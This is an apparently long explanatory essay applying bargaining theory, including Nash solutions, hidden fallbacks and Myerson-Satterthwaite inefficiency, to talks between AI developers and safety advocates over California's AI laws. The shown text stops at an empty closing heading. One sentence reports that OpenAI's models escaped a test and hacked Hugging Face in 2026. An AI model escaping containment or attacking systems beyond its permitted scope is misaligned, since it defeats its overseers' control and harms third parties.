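# How AI developers and safety advocacy groups negotiate safety standards when neither knows the other's fallback

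## What do AI developers and safety groups bargain over, and what is a disagreement point?

Since 2024, the companies that train the most capable AI models have negotiated with organisations that campaign for limits on those models over what the companies must do to keep their products safe. Most of the bargaining has been in American state capitals, above all Sacramento. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws.

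Legislators write such laws, and governors sign or veto them. The companies and campaigners can only try to persuade them, and at some point each has to decide whether the proposed text is better than what would happen if it refused. A party's disagreement point, or *fallback*, is what it expects to get if there is no agreement. Each side has a fair idea of its own fallback but can only guess at the other's.

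### The parties and the terms

The companies in these negotiations are *frontier developers*, which laws usually define by computing power and revenue. California's SB 53, which passed in September 2025, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and imposes heavier duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. According to the San Francisco Public Press, five Bay Area companies met both thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Trade groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and TechNet do much of the arguing for the industry.

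The other camp is larger and more mixed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed more than fifty supporters in its analysis of SB 53. Some worry mainly about catastrophic accidents and misuse (the Future of Life Institute, the Secure AI Project), others about children (Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction) or privacy (Oakland Privacy). The list also includes several labour unions and Anthropic.

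Neither camp should be treated as a single bargainer. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic disagreed with other large technology firms over a Massachusetts proposal to make developers hire independent evaluators every four months. When Common Sense Media agreed with OpenAI on a children's safety measure, two other advocacy groups circulated a letter against it. LAist reported their complaint that the measure would shield technology companies from accountability.

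AI developers and safety groups bargain mostly over wording, which can change a law substantially. Before passing SB 53, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Audits come up repeatedly. Legislators struck them from SB 243, a 2025 bill on companion chatbots, and a year later a new chatbot law, SB 1119, required independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

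Other negotiations take place through ballot measures, voluntary codes and consultations. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each sent California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposals on how to check and stop dangerous models. A Russian-language account, *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), compares them. Anthropic wanted a state-run common fund to pay the evaluators, so that no company pays its own examiner. It also wanted the attorney general to be able to ask a court to suspend a model. OpenAI wanted yearly compliance audits, separate technical reviews when serious risks appear, and a duty on developers to build and use emergency shutdown mechanisms. Newsom's own recommendations came out on 18 November and went further than either proposal on shutdown. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports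 that the state itself would be able to order a shutdown in an emergency.

Developers and advocacy groups rarely make deals directly with each other. The best-known deal dates from January 2026, when OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their rival ballot measures. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* called the announcement "a surprising turn of events", and two California legislators promptly replied that the legislature still had its own work to do. Usually the two sides settle nothing with each other. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's negotiator on the law, a chatbot statute that Newsom signed in September 2026, dealt with the three legislators who wrote it, and that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part. The governor's office, companies, advocates and academics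 all contributed to the late amendments to SB 53, but the bill author's staff told the San Francisco Public Press that they were unable to say who had made the individual edits.

So a model with two bargainers leaves out the governor, who has preferences of his own and whose veto can give one side its fallback even if that side does nothing. The two-party model is still the right place to start, because it isolates how the prospect of no deal affects the terms the two sides agree to.

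### Fallback, reservation value and bargaining zone

Negotiation teachers call the fallback a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, corrects some common misreadings of the term. A party with only bad options still has a fallback, and that fallback may be to keep negotiating with the same people after a refusal. An advocacy group's fallback might be next year's bill or a ballot measure, while a developer's might be a veto or a federal law that overrides state law (*preemption*).

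A party's fallback determines its *reservation value*, the worst terms it would accept rather than take the fallback. A developer might accept a yearly audit but would rather fight than accept a clause that lets individual users sue. The *bargaining zone* is the set of terms that both sides prefer to their fallbacks. This zone can be empty, in which case, according to Rowe's *More Terms in Negotiation*, the parties will not settle unless at least one of them changes its reservation value.

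A bargaining zone usually holds many possible deals, so we need a further theory to predict which one the parties will pick. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives the classic answer, starting from a few conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. The parties should not settle on one deal when another would be better for both. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. If some of the deals they would not have chosen become unavailable, their choice should stay the same. Each party's satisfaction is measured on its own scale with arbitrary units, so changing the units should not change the settlement. The only settlement that meets all these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks.

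Suppose a developer and a coalition of advocates have 100 units of value to divide. The developer's fallback is worth 20 to it and the advocates' fallback is worth 10 to them. If the developer gets x and the advocates get y, the Nash solution maximises

(x − 20) × (y − 10), where x + y = 100.

The fallbacks use up 30 units, which leaves 70 that exist only if the parties agree. The product is largest when they share those 70 equally, 35 each, so the developer ends up with 55 and the advocates with 45. (The product is then 35 × 35 = 1,225. An even split of the whole 100 would give 30 × 40 = 1,200.)

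If the developer's fallback rises to 40, perhaps because a friendlier governor takes office, and the advocates' stays at 10, only 50 units depend on agreement. Each side gains 25, so the developer gets 65 and the advocates get 35. The advocates lose 10 units even though their own fallback hasn't changed and the developer never uses its fallback. If the developer's fallback rose above 90, the bargaining zone would be empty, and there would be no surplus to divide under the Nash solution.

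According to van Damme and Lang (2022), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, under all the major bargaining solutions, not only Nash's, when a player's fallback improves, the outcome moves in that player's favour or at least does not move against them. This matches the usual advice to improve one's alternatives before negotiating.

Nash's assumptions are strong, however. He supposed that the two bargainers are equally skilled, that each has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other", and that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. The last assumption often fails in AI politics, since a developer can fund a campaign against a bill and an advocacy group can file a ballot measure. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to cases involving threats. The assumption of full knowledge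 is harder to give up. A developer can say that its fallback has improved, but the advocates may be unable to check, and van Damme and Lang ask why the advocates should then respond at all.

### What makes up a developer's fallback

The outcome of a fallback is usually uncertain, so its value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Negotiation, a Harvard Law School newsletter, gives the example of a shareholder in a lawsuit. He has a 70% chance of winning $10 million and a 30% chance of winning $3 million, and litigation will cost him $500,000. His fallback of going to court is therefore worth $7.4 million, and he should not settle for less.

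The same sum works for a developer facing a bill. The figures here are invented. Suppose that without a deal the advocates' preferred text goes to the governor. A veto would leave the developer with 60 units and a signature with 10, and the campaign costs 10. If the developer puts the chance of a veto at 40%, its fallback is worth 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 − 10 = 20. If it puts the chance at 80%, the answer is 40. Those are the two fallbacks in the example above, and the whole difference between them is one probability in the heads of a few executives and lobbyists. (A likelier veto would also hurt the advocates' fallback, which would move the terms further still.)

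Outsiders have some evidence about that probability. Newsom vetoed SB 53's stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024, after 165 companies and organisations registered opposition. In October 2025 he vetoed AB 1064, a bill on children's use of chatbots, after what its sponsor called a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign (Common Sense Media, *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, 2025). But lobbying figures come late. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* reports that while Newsom was still deciding on that year's chatbot legislation, the state had not yet published disclosures for the quarter in which lobbying had probably peaked. Disclosures also don't show how much more a company was ready to spend.

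The cost of complying is no easier to observe. CalChamber, TechNet and another trade group told the legislature that SB 53 set an unnecessary schedule of quarterly reports and could lead to a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. Anthropic told the legislature that the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, but both statements could be true, since the cost may differ a good deal from firm to firm.

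The courts also remain available whether or not the two sides reach a deal. When OpenAI made its agreement with Common Sense Media, it was facing several lawsuits, and the plaintiffs in four of them claimed that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide. Only the company and its lawyers can assess those cases from the inside, and they have good reason to keep their assessment private. Trade groups' objections give some indication of how much liability matters. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed another chatbot bill partly because of how it would interact with the *private right of action* in SB 243, which lets individuals sue under the law.

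Fear of rivals can make a developer's fallback more or less attractive. In its letter on SB 53, Anthropic argued that without a law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. A company that believes this has something to lose if a bill fails. The trade groups worried instead that the revenue threshold would burden large American firms and leave out smaller makers of powerful models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. A firm that expects a law to put it at a disadvantage against such competitors will be fairly content with the status quo.

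All of these quantities change over time. OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, it asked California to strengthen the same law after its own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Elections also change fallbacks. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and that a Democratic representative was redrafting a federal AI bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. A developer that had been counting on Congress to override the state laws probably had a worse fallback at the end of that month than at the start.

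### What makes up an advocacy group's fallback

Money and campaign capacity come first because they determine whether a group can bypass the legislature. OpenAI and Common Sense Media needed 874,641 signatures to put their merged measure before California's voters, CalMatters (2026) reported. The campaign that follows can be expensive. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other gig-economy companies spent $200 million on their own ballot measure, and won. An advocacy group's initiative filing is public, but the group knows much better than its opponents whether its donors would pay for a campaign.

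Whether a group would rather have no law than a weak one is the hardest thing to observe, and two California bills from September 2025 show how little its public positions may reveal. Tech Oversight California withdrew its support for SB 243 after amendments removed third-party audits, exempted video games and smart speakers, and loosened other protections. In *SB 243*, a letter to the bill's author, the group's director, Haworth (2025), wrote that the changes would give parents "a false sense of protection" and set a precedent that other states might follow. KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025) reports that the state's paediatricians' association also withdrew its support. That same week, legislators removed the audits from SB 53, yet Tech Oversight California was still listed as a supporter of that bill, though the committee cautioned that some groups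 might not have had time to update their positions. An opponent estimating how much weakening the group would tolerate would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two bills.

Refusing also did not get the group its preferred alternative, and Newsom signed SB 243 anyway. An advocacy group that walks away from a bill gives up its influence over the text and its share of the credit, and the bill may still pass.

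A group's beliefs about risk can make it more or less willing to accept a weak law. A group that expects serious harm soon will see another year without a law as very dangerous, which makes a weak law more attractive. But if it also expects a weak law to reduce pressure for a stronger one and prevent it from passing, the same fear is a reason to hold out. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, described transparency rules as "evidence-generating policy" that could guide later regulation, which gave him a reason to accept modest terms, partly as a step toward a better law.

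Each side therefore has to estimate the other's fallback and reservation point, as the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School advises negotiators to do. An opening offer may be close to a party's reservation point or far from it, and the other side can't tell which from the text alone. In autumn 2026 someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, inferred from the draft that the company would accept a compromise he found unacceptable. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted to see in law, and that its language on preemption needed work.

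### Stakes in different currencies

Both sides value the 100 units in the example alike and can pass them back and forth like money, but this isn't true of most terms of a safety law. Nash's first illustration was a barter between two people, Bill and Jack, who own things such as a book, a pen and a knife and have no cash. In the solution, Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, but these gains can't be compared because the two scales have no common unit.

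A developer can put a dollar figure on most of its losses, such as engineers' time, a delayed release, a fine or a damages award, but the harms that advocates want to prevent are uncertain in size and kind. Woodside said of AI that "we don't really know what the harms are going to be". SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An earlier version set the number of people at 100, and a spokesman for the bill's author explained that "we had to pick a number".

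These harms would also fall mainly on people outside the negotiation, such as children who use chatbots or the victims of an attack. An advocacy group loses no revenue when a bill fails. Its loss is the harm it estimates others will suffer, and an opponent can always suspect that the group has inflated that estimate to gain leverage. The developer would pay only a fraction of the damage under the law itself. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that SB 53's maximum penalty for an incident that kills 50 people equals $20,000 a life, for companies with a combined market value of nearly $5.7 trillion.

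Developers would not escape the rest entirely. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told a hearing that if something went badly wrong, there would be a strong public reaction that could really stifle innovation. A developer that takes this risk seriously has its own reason to want some rules, and how seriously it takes the risk is another part of its fallback that the advocates cannot see.

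## Can a fallback that nobody else can see change the terms of a deal?

In the 100-unit example, a developer whose fallback rose from 20 to 40 got 65 units instead of 55 because the advocates knew about the rise. Now suppose the advocates can't see the developer's fallback. It is either 20 or 40, with equal probability, and only the developer knows which. Everyone knows the advocates' fallback is 10. Call a developer with a fallback of 20 weak and one with a fallback of 40 strong.

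The advocates would learn nothing from asking the developer for its fallback if they always applied Nash's solution to the answer. A developer that claimed 40 would get 65 and one that claimed 20 would get 55, so every developer would claim 40.

To keep a weak developer honest, a claim of 40 has to carry a risk that a strong developer minds less. A risk of breakdown does this, since a weak developer would then get only 20. Let q be the chance that a claim of 40 leads to a deal. A weak developer gets 55 if it is honest. If it lies, it gets 65 with probability q and 20 otherwise. Honesty therefore requires

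55 ≥ 65q + 20(1 − q),

so q can be at most 7/9. After a claim of 40, talks must break down at least 2/9 of the time, although everyone knows that a deal would create at least 50 units of gain.

At that rate, a strong developer expects about 59.4 units under the honest-claims procedure, while a weak one gets 55, so a strong hidden fallback does improve the developer's terms. But everyone does better if the parties ignore the fallback and always give the developer 60. The advocates then get 40 instead of an average of 37.2.

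### The model

Van Damme and Lang show that this conflict between efficient deals and terms that respond to hidden fallbacks is quite general. In their simplest case, two players must agree on which of them gets an indivisible dollar, and if they can't agree, each gets 25 cents. A deal offers each player only a chance at the dollar, while the 25 cents are certain, so the more cautious player has the better fallback. Under the standard bargaining solutions, that player gets the dollar with a higher probability. But if each player's attitude to risk is private, and both know that each prefers a fair coin toss for the dollar to 25 cents, then any procedure that treats the players symmetrically and always ends in a deal must be equivalent to the coin toss, however cautious either player is.

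In the general model, two players choose from a finite list of agreements and can also use lotteries between them. Both know what every agreement is worth to each of them. Only the value each player places on disagreement is private. It can take finitely many values, called the player's *types*, and the players share a view of how likely each pair of types is. Each player would rather have no deal than the other's favourite agreement, so they have to compromise to reach a deal. It is also common knowledge that disagreement is inefficient. This means that for every possible pair of fallbacks, some agreement or lottery is better for both players, both know this, and each knows that the other knows it.

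Real negotiators make offers, bluff, stall and call in mediators, so a result about one procedure would be of little use. The *revelation principle*, a standard tool of game theory, covers all procedures. For any procedure, we can imagine a mediator who privately asks each party for its fallback and then plays the strategy that the party would have used, which leads to the same outcomes. Nobody gains by lying to the mediator, because a lie would only make the mediator play a strategy that the party could have chosen for itself and didn't. So whatever a negotiation can achieve, an incentive compatible procedure in which the parties report their fallbacks honestly can achieve too. The mediator is hypothetical, so the principle doesn't require real companies to confide in anyone.

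### Why efficient terms cannot depend on a hidden fallback

When fallbacks are statistically independent, a party learns nothing about the other side's fallback from its own. If a procedure always ends in agreement, nobody ever receives a fallback. Developers with weak and strong fallbacks then both want to make the report that brings the best terms on average, and they have the same expectations about what the advocates will report. If claiming 40 brought better terms than claiming 20, both types would claim 40. For both to report honestly, their reports must therefore bring equally good terms on average. This argument holds for any set of possible compromises and any number of parties.

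In AI politics, however, the two sides' fallbacks are unlikely to be independent. A governor's veto helps developers and hurts a bill's supporters, so developers with strong fallbacks will tend to face advocates with weak ones. The advocates could then check a developer's claim about its fallback against what they have heard from the governor's office. Van Damme and Lang expected that efficient terms could respond to fallbacks that are negatively correlated in this way, but they proved that the terms cannot.

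Under their Theorem 1, any efficient procedure gives a party the same expected payoff whatever its fallback, provided two conditions hold. First, the *Pareto frontier*, which plots the efficient agreements by what each side gets, must be a straight line, as it is when the parties can pass units back and forth one for one. Second, every combination of the two sides' possible fallbacks must have a nonzero chance of occurring.

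In the proof, the reports are moves in a game. An efficient procedure always hands out all 100 units, so the game is constant-sum: if changing a report gains one side some units, the other side loses the same number. Each side can therefore guarantee itself an average amount, whatever the other does, by choosing its reports well, at random if necessary. The two guaranteed amounts add up to 100. For example, they might be 60 for the developer and 40 for the advocates.

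A developer of either type can ignore its true fallback and play the strategy that guarantees 60, so honest reporting must give each type at least 60, or that type would misreport. If a strong developer got 65, developers would average more than 60 and the advocates less than 40, but the advocates can guarantee themselves 40 in the same way. So both types of developer get exactly 60, the *value* of the game. Correlation makes no difference, because the guarantee holds whatever the other side reports.

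The theorem doesn't determine the value. In the example, any fixed share between 40 and 90 for the developer is acceptable to everyone. A weak developer benefits from the advocates' uncertainty, since it gets at least 40 when it would have accepted anything above 20. The range of acceptable terms depends on which fallbacks the advocates think the developer might have, regardless of its true fallback.

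A fixed deal can also match the expected payoffs of any efficient procedure, so the parties don't have to reveal anything about their fallbacks. Van Damme and Lang point out that this is an advantage when that information is sensitive. A company's private view of the lawsuits against it would be an example.

Hidden strength can go unrewarded in contracts too. In *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, Li (2026) studies a party that offers a contract and may later break it. In the main example, a borrower that defaults loses an endowment, so a larger endowment makes its promise to repay more credible. When the lender can see the endowment, a borrower with 0.75 offers 50% interest and earns 0.25, while a borrower with about 0.31 can credibly offer only 25% and earns about 0.19. When the lender can't see it, both earn about 0.19. The result depends on how the lender is assumed to interpret unexpected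 offers, and it concerns a single contract. Li acknowledges that earlier work on repeated relationships found that private information does shape contracts. The result may therefore apply less well to AI policy, where the same companies and campaigners meet every session.

### Insisting on equal gains

The Nash solution in our example gives both sides equal gains over their fallbacks, a principle that seems fair but works badly when fallbacks are private. Van Damme and Lang apply it when each party knows only its own fallback. Each type of each party must then expect the same gain, g, so a weak developer should expect 20 + g and a strong one 40 + g.

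Now let a weak developer claim 40, and let b be the chance that this claim ends in breakdown. The weak developer gets whatever a strong one would get, except that in a breakdown it falls back to 20 instead of 40. Its expected payoff from lying is

40 + g − 20b,

and this must not exceed the 20 + g that it gets from honesty. So b must be 1. To make equal gains compatible with honesty, the procedure has to end in breakdown every time a developer claims 40.

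With independent fallbacks, the same reasoning applies to every type on either side except the weakest, so a deal is possible only when both parties have their lowest fallback. Even that deal is impossible if the parties have no money to share its benefits among types. In one example from the paper, each side has a fallback of 0.1 or 0.4 with equal probability. Only two weak parties reach a deal, so three meetings out of four end in disagreement. When a weak party meets a strong one, it pays 0.1 to equalise the types' expected gains, which are just 0.05 each.

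The 2/9 procedure was less destructive because it was less strict. It split the gains equally within each deal, but a weak developer could expect to gain 35 units and a strong one only about 19.

### Does it still pay to improve one's fallback?

Roger Fisher and William Ury popularized the BATNA in *Getting to Yes* (1981). "The better your BATNA, the greater your power", they wrote, and the Program on Negotiation's *BATNA Strategy* repeats the advice in much the same words. Van Damme and Lang consider this advice incomplete, because the outcome may not depend on a fallback that the other side can't observe. They admit that their model can't test the advice directly, since nobody in it chooses a fallback.

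*Investing in Outside Options in Bargaining* (De Magistris, 2021) models a buyer who can spend money on finding another supplier before he negotiates with a seller. The seller sees neither the effort nor the result, and trade between the two is always worthwhile. If the bargaining procedure favours the buyer, he gets the whole surplus and doesn't look for an alternative. If it favours the seller, she sets one price, which only matches the worst alternative the buyer could have found. Under the paper's main assumptions about search costs, the buyer then gambles on finding either an excellent alternative or a useless one. If he finds the excellent one, he takes it. Otherwise he buys from the seller, who keeps all the gains from trade.

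So the buyer's investment gives him an alternative, but no better terms from this seller. He also spends more on the search than is best for the two of them together. De Magistris finds the same investment when the seller can observe it but the two can't write a contract about it. This overspending disappears if they can agree beforehand that the buyer will get a low price for not searching.

An advocacy group that quietly lines up donors for a ballot measure is in a similar position. The donors will help if talks fail, but if talks are certain to succeed, donors that the companies don't know about can't improve the deal. By contrast, the Democrats' victory in November 2026 publicly changed the prospects for federal preemption, so it could change the terms of a deal without anyone having to take a developer's word for it. A group can also try to prove that its fallback is real by acting on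 it, for instance by collecting signatures.

Even visible fallbacks seem to move terms less than theory predicts. In an experiment in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, everyone knew both fallbacks and the amount to be divided, yet participants responded only about half as much as predicted to changes in either fallback. In our example, that would reduce the developer's extra 10 units to about 5. Participants also under-responded in Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), where they had to earn their fallbacks and, about a quarter of the time, one bargainer's fallback was worth more than half of the total. Professional lobbyists may well push harder than participants in these laboratory games, but the findings are another reason not to infer a side's power directly from its fallback.

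Making a fallback visible can also limit what its owner does next. Hwang and Li (2017), in *Transparency of outside options in bargaining*, study a seller who names a series of prices while the buyer waits for an alternative to arrive. If the alternative's arrival is public, the buyer has to take it immediately.

### Where Theorem 1 stops

Theorem 1 no longer holds if some combination of fallbacks is impossible. Suppose the advocates' fallback is always 0 when the developer's is 40, and always 20 when the developer's is 20. Each side can then work out the other's fallback from its own. The parties can agree to use the Nash terms (70 for a strong developer, 50 for a weak one) if their reports match, and to have no deal if they don't. If a weak developer claimed 40, its report wouldn't match the advocates', and it would get its fallback of 20 instead of 50. Honest reports always match, so the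 talks never break down.

On a straight frontier, it isn't enough for honest reports to be consistent almost all the time. If they contradict each other even once in a hundred cases, an efficient procedure must still produce a deal in that case, and the constant-sum argument applies again. The parties could instead keep the threat of breakdown and lose one deal in a hundred. That loss is small, and once the parties tolerate it, terms can respond to hidden fallbacks, so the result depends heavily on requiring efficiency.

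Van Damme and Lang don't find that option attractive, because parties who see a good deal collapse have a strong reason to start talking again. If a weak developer expects the talks to resume, it risks less by claiming 40. The 2/9 procedure therefore works only if a breakdown lasts. The end of a legislative session may make it last, though a bill can come back the next year.

Theorem 1 also fails with three or more parties whose fallbacks are correlated. In the paper's example, three players each want a different outcome and have either a good or a bad fallback. If all three report the same type of fallback, each has an equal chance of getting its favourite outcome. If only two match, those two have equal chances and the third has none. With one choice of probabilities, a player with a good fallback gets its favourite outcome 39% of the time and a player with a bad one 28%, and the players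 always reach a deal. This matters for AI laws, which usually involve several companies, several advocacy groups and a governor. A legislator who hears five developers predict a veto can compare their accounts.

Another exception arises when the frontier is curved, meaning that a compromise is better for both sides than a coin toss between their favourite outcomes. This is common when the parties care about different terms, as developers and advocates do. In the paper's example, each side's favourite outcome is worth 1 to it and 0 to the other, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to both. If both sides claim to be strong, the procedure gives one of them everything and the other nothing. Either outcome is efficient, since neither side can gain without the other losing, but each side gets only 0.5 on average. Contradictory claims therefore leave both sides worse off on average than the compromise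 would, even though talks don't break down. Strong parties end up with about 0.75 and weak ones with about 0.58.

The example needs at least three types on each side and an almost perfect negative correlation between the two sides' fallbacks. Van Damme and Lang prove that if either side has only two types, efficient terms can't depend on fallbacks, even when the frontier is curved. The same is true for any number of types if the fallbacks are independent.

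### Do both sides know that a deal beats no deal?

The argument so far depends on each side knowing that the other could gain from a deal. This assumption was probably most plausible for the rival ballot measures of OpenAI and Common Sense Media. Both sides had to collect signatures and could expect an expensive campaign, so each could see that the other could gain from merging the measures.

The assumption that both sides know an acceptable deal exists is harder to defend for bills. Tech Oversight California may have thought the amended SB 243 was worse than no law but still preferred some other compromise to no law. The companies couldn't be sure that such a compromise existed. A developer that expects federal preemption, or another veto from Newsom, may also prefer no deal to anything its opponents would accept.

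If the developer's fallback is 95, the bargaining zone is empty. The fallback then determines what the developer gets, but only because the developer walks away. The range of possible fallbacks can be a problem even if every pair that actually occurs leaves something to share. Suppose the developer's fallback is 20 or 60 and the advocates' is 10 or 50, but 60 and 50 never occur together. No fixed split can give the developer at least 60 and the advocates at least 50. Van Damme and Lang show that in such a case no procedure can both produce an efficient deal after every pair of reports and respect every fallback.

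*Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design* (Compte and Jehiel, 2009) concludes that some inefficiency is inevitable when parties can refuse a deal up to the last moment, receive no outside subsidy, and each hold some of the private information. This is true however that information is correlated.

Part of the argument for independent fallbacks holds even if the fallbacks are not independent. If two claims are both certain to lead to a deal, they must lead to equally good terms on average, because otherwise everyone would make the more profitable claim. A developer can therefore get better terms by claiming a hidden strength only if the claim also makes a deal less likely.

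Van Damme and Lang also assume that both sides know what each possible agreement is worth to the other. AI talks differ from the model here too, and this difference may matter as much. Advocates who heard the industry's conflicting accounts of SB 53 had to guess both what the law would cost each company and what each company expected to happen without it.

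## Why do talks fail when an agreement would leave both sides better off?

Suppose a developer and a coalition of advocates are negotiating over a yearly audit, and neither knows whether any deal is possible. The audit would cost the developer between 0 and 100 units and would be worth between 0 and 100 units to the advocates. Each side knows its own figure and thinks every figure in the range is equally likely for the other. The advocates can offer concessions elsewhere in the bill, such as lower fines, in exchange for the audit. The developer would rather have no deal than accept concessions worth less to it than the audit would cost.

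A bargaining zone exists whenever the audit is worth more to the advocates than it costs the developer, which happens half the time. Ideally the parties would reach a deal in all of those cases and in no others. Fixed terms solved van Damme and Lang's problem, but they don't work here because no single price is acceptable to everyone who could gain. At a price of 50, a developer with a cost of 60 would refuse a deal with advocates who value the audit at 90.

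### Why no procedure finds every worthwhile deal

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that the ideal cannot be achieved under certain conditions. They considered a seller who owns one object and a buyer who may want it, which correspond to the developer and the advocates in the audit example. The theorem assumes that the values the two parties place on the object are independent, and that each value can fall anywhere within its range. The ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worthwhile. Both parties are neutral towards risk and can pay each other in something like money. Either can stay away if it expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider subsidises the deal.

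Talks fail because giving both sides a reason to be honest can take more money than an agreement would generate. A developer with a cost of 30 would like to claim 50, because a higher claim brings a higher price. Paying the developer what the audit is worth to the advocates, and charging the advocates what it costs the developer, would remove this temptation. Neither side's report would then affect its own price, so neither would have a reason to lie. But if the audit costs the developer 30 and is worth 60 to the advocates, the developer receives 60 and the advocates pay 30. Each side gains 30, but the audit creates a total gain of only 30, so someone else has to supply the other 30.

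Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated the smallest outside subsidy that would make a fully efficient procedure possible. In the audit example, it is 16.7 units per negotiation, which equals the average gain from reaching every worthwhile deal. The proof uses the revelation principle, so it applies to every bargaining procedure.

The theorem no longer holds if only a few values are possible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's counterexample, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. If they trade at 2 whenever both are willing, they make every worthwhile deal. But if there is even a small chance of each value in between, no procedure can be fully efficient. A company's estimate of what a law will cost could be almost any number, so the theorem probably describes real bills better than the two-value example does.

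Talks can also fail because each side is free to refuse to take part. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found procedures that are always efficient and need no subsidy, but some parties may expect to lose by taking part in them. Legislators have an advantage in using such a procedure because they can impose a law on people who expect to lose from it. But the losing side can still lobby for a veto, go to court or turn to Congress, so it keeps much of its freedom to refuse.

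### How much the parties lose

The theorem does not establish how many worthwhile deals fail. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analysed a simple procedure in which the buyer and seller submit sealed offers. If the buyer offers at least as much as the seller asks, they trade at the average of the two prices. Otherwise they don't trade.

Both sides have a reason to exaggerate. If the developer asks for slightly more, it loses a few deals but gets a better price in the rest. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium for costs and values spread evenly from 0 to 100, in which the developer asks for two-thirds of its cost plus 25 and the advocates offer two-thirds of their value plus 8.3.

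Take a developer with a cost of 30 and advocates who value the audit at 60. The developer asks for 45, the advocates offer 48.3, and they settle at 46.7. If the developer's cost is 40 instead, it asks for 51.7. The advocates still offer 48.3, so the talks fail, although a deal would have created 20 units of gain. In general, the parties reach a deal only if

(2/3) × value + 8.3 ≥ (2/3) × cost + 25,

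which means that the value must exceed the cost by at least 25.

The parties therefore make only 9/16 (56%) of the worthwhile deals. The ones they miss are the least valuable, so they still capture an average of 14.1 of a possible 16.7 units, or about 84%. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure does better in this case. Under any rules, the deals that go through must have an average gap of at least 50 between value and cost, but the average gap across all worthwhile deals is only 33, so some of the deals with small gaps have to fail.

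A much simpler rule, a fixed price of 50 that either side can refuse, does almost as well. It gets the parties 12.5 of the 16.7 units, or 75%. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can always achieve at least half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. A clause that legislators copy from another state's law could work as a fixed price, since neither side has to reveal anything to accept or reject it.

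### Delay as a way of finding out who is strong

Sealed offers allow only one exchange, but legislators can reintroduce a failed bill the next year. A side that refuses an offer and waits shows that delay hurts it relatively little, and the other side can use this to learn how strong the refusing side is.

As in the earlier example, the developer's fallback is 20 if it is weak and 40 if it is strong. There are 100 units to divide, and the advocates' fallback is 10. The advocates make one offer this year and, if the developer refuses it, a last offer next year. A year's delay reduces each side's gain from the deal by 30%. The advocates think there is an 80% chance that the developer is weak.

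They could offer the developer 41 immediately. Both types would accept, and the advocates would gain 49. Or they could offer 35 this year and 41 next year. A weak developer gains 15 by accepting now and 0.7 × 21 = 14.7 by waiting, so it accepts. A strong developer refuses 35, which is less than its fallback, and takes 41 a year later. The advocates can then expect to gain

0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 49 = 50.9,

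which is better than 49. So they start with the tougher offer, even though one time in five the delay costs the two sides 15 units between them.

The strong developer gets better terms than the weak one, but only because it waits. If delay reduced the deal's value by only 10%, a weak developer would wait too (0.9 × 21 = 18.9), and the advocates would learn nothing from a refusal. They would have to offer more at the start or give up on telling the two types apart. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* analyzes a richer model, in which neither side knows the other's valuation, and finds that the parties reveal their private information gradually, and faster when they lose more from delay. When gains are evenly spread, as the paper assumes, the side that loses more from delay is at a disadvantage, though this isn't true for every distribution.

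California's frontier AI law roughly fits this pattern, since the milder SB 53 passed a year after SB 1047 failed. But the governor vetoed SB 1047, and his own preferences may explain the sequence even if advocates weren't screening developers.

### Why the parties can't simply tell each other

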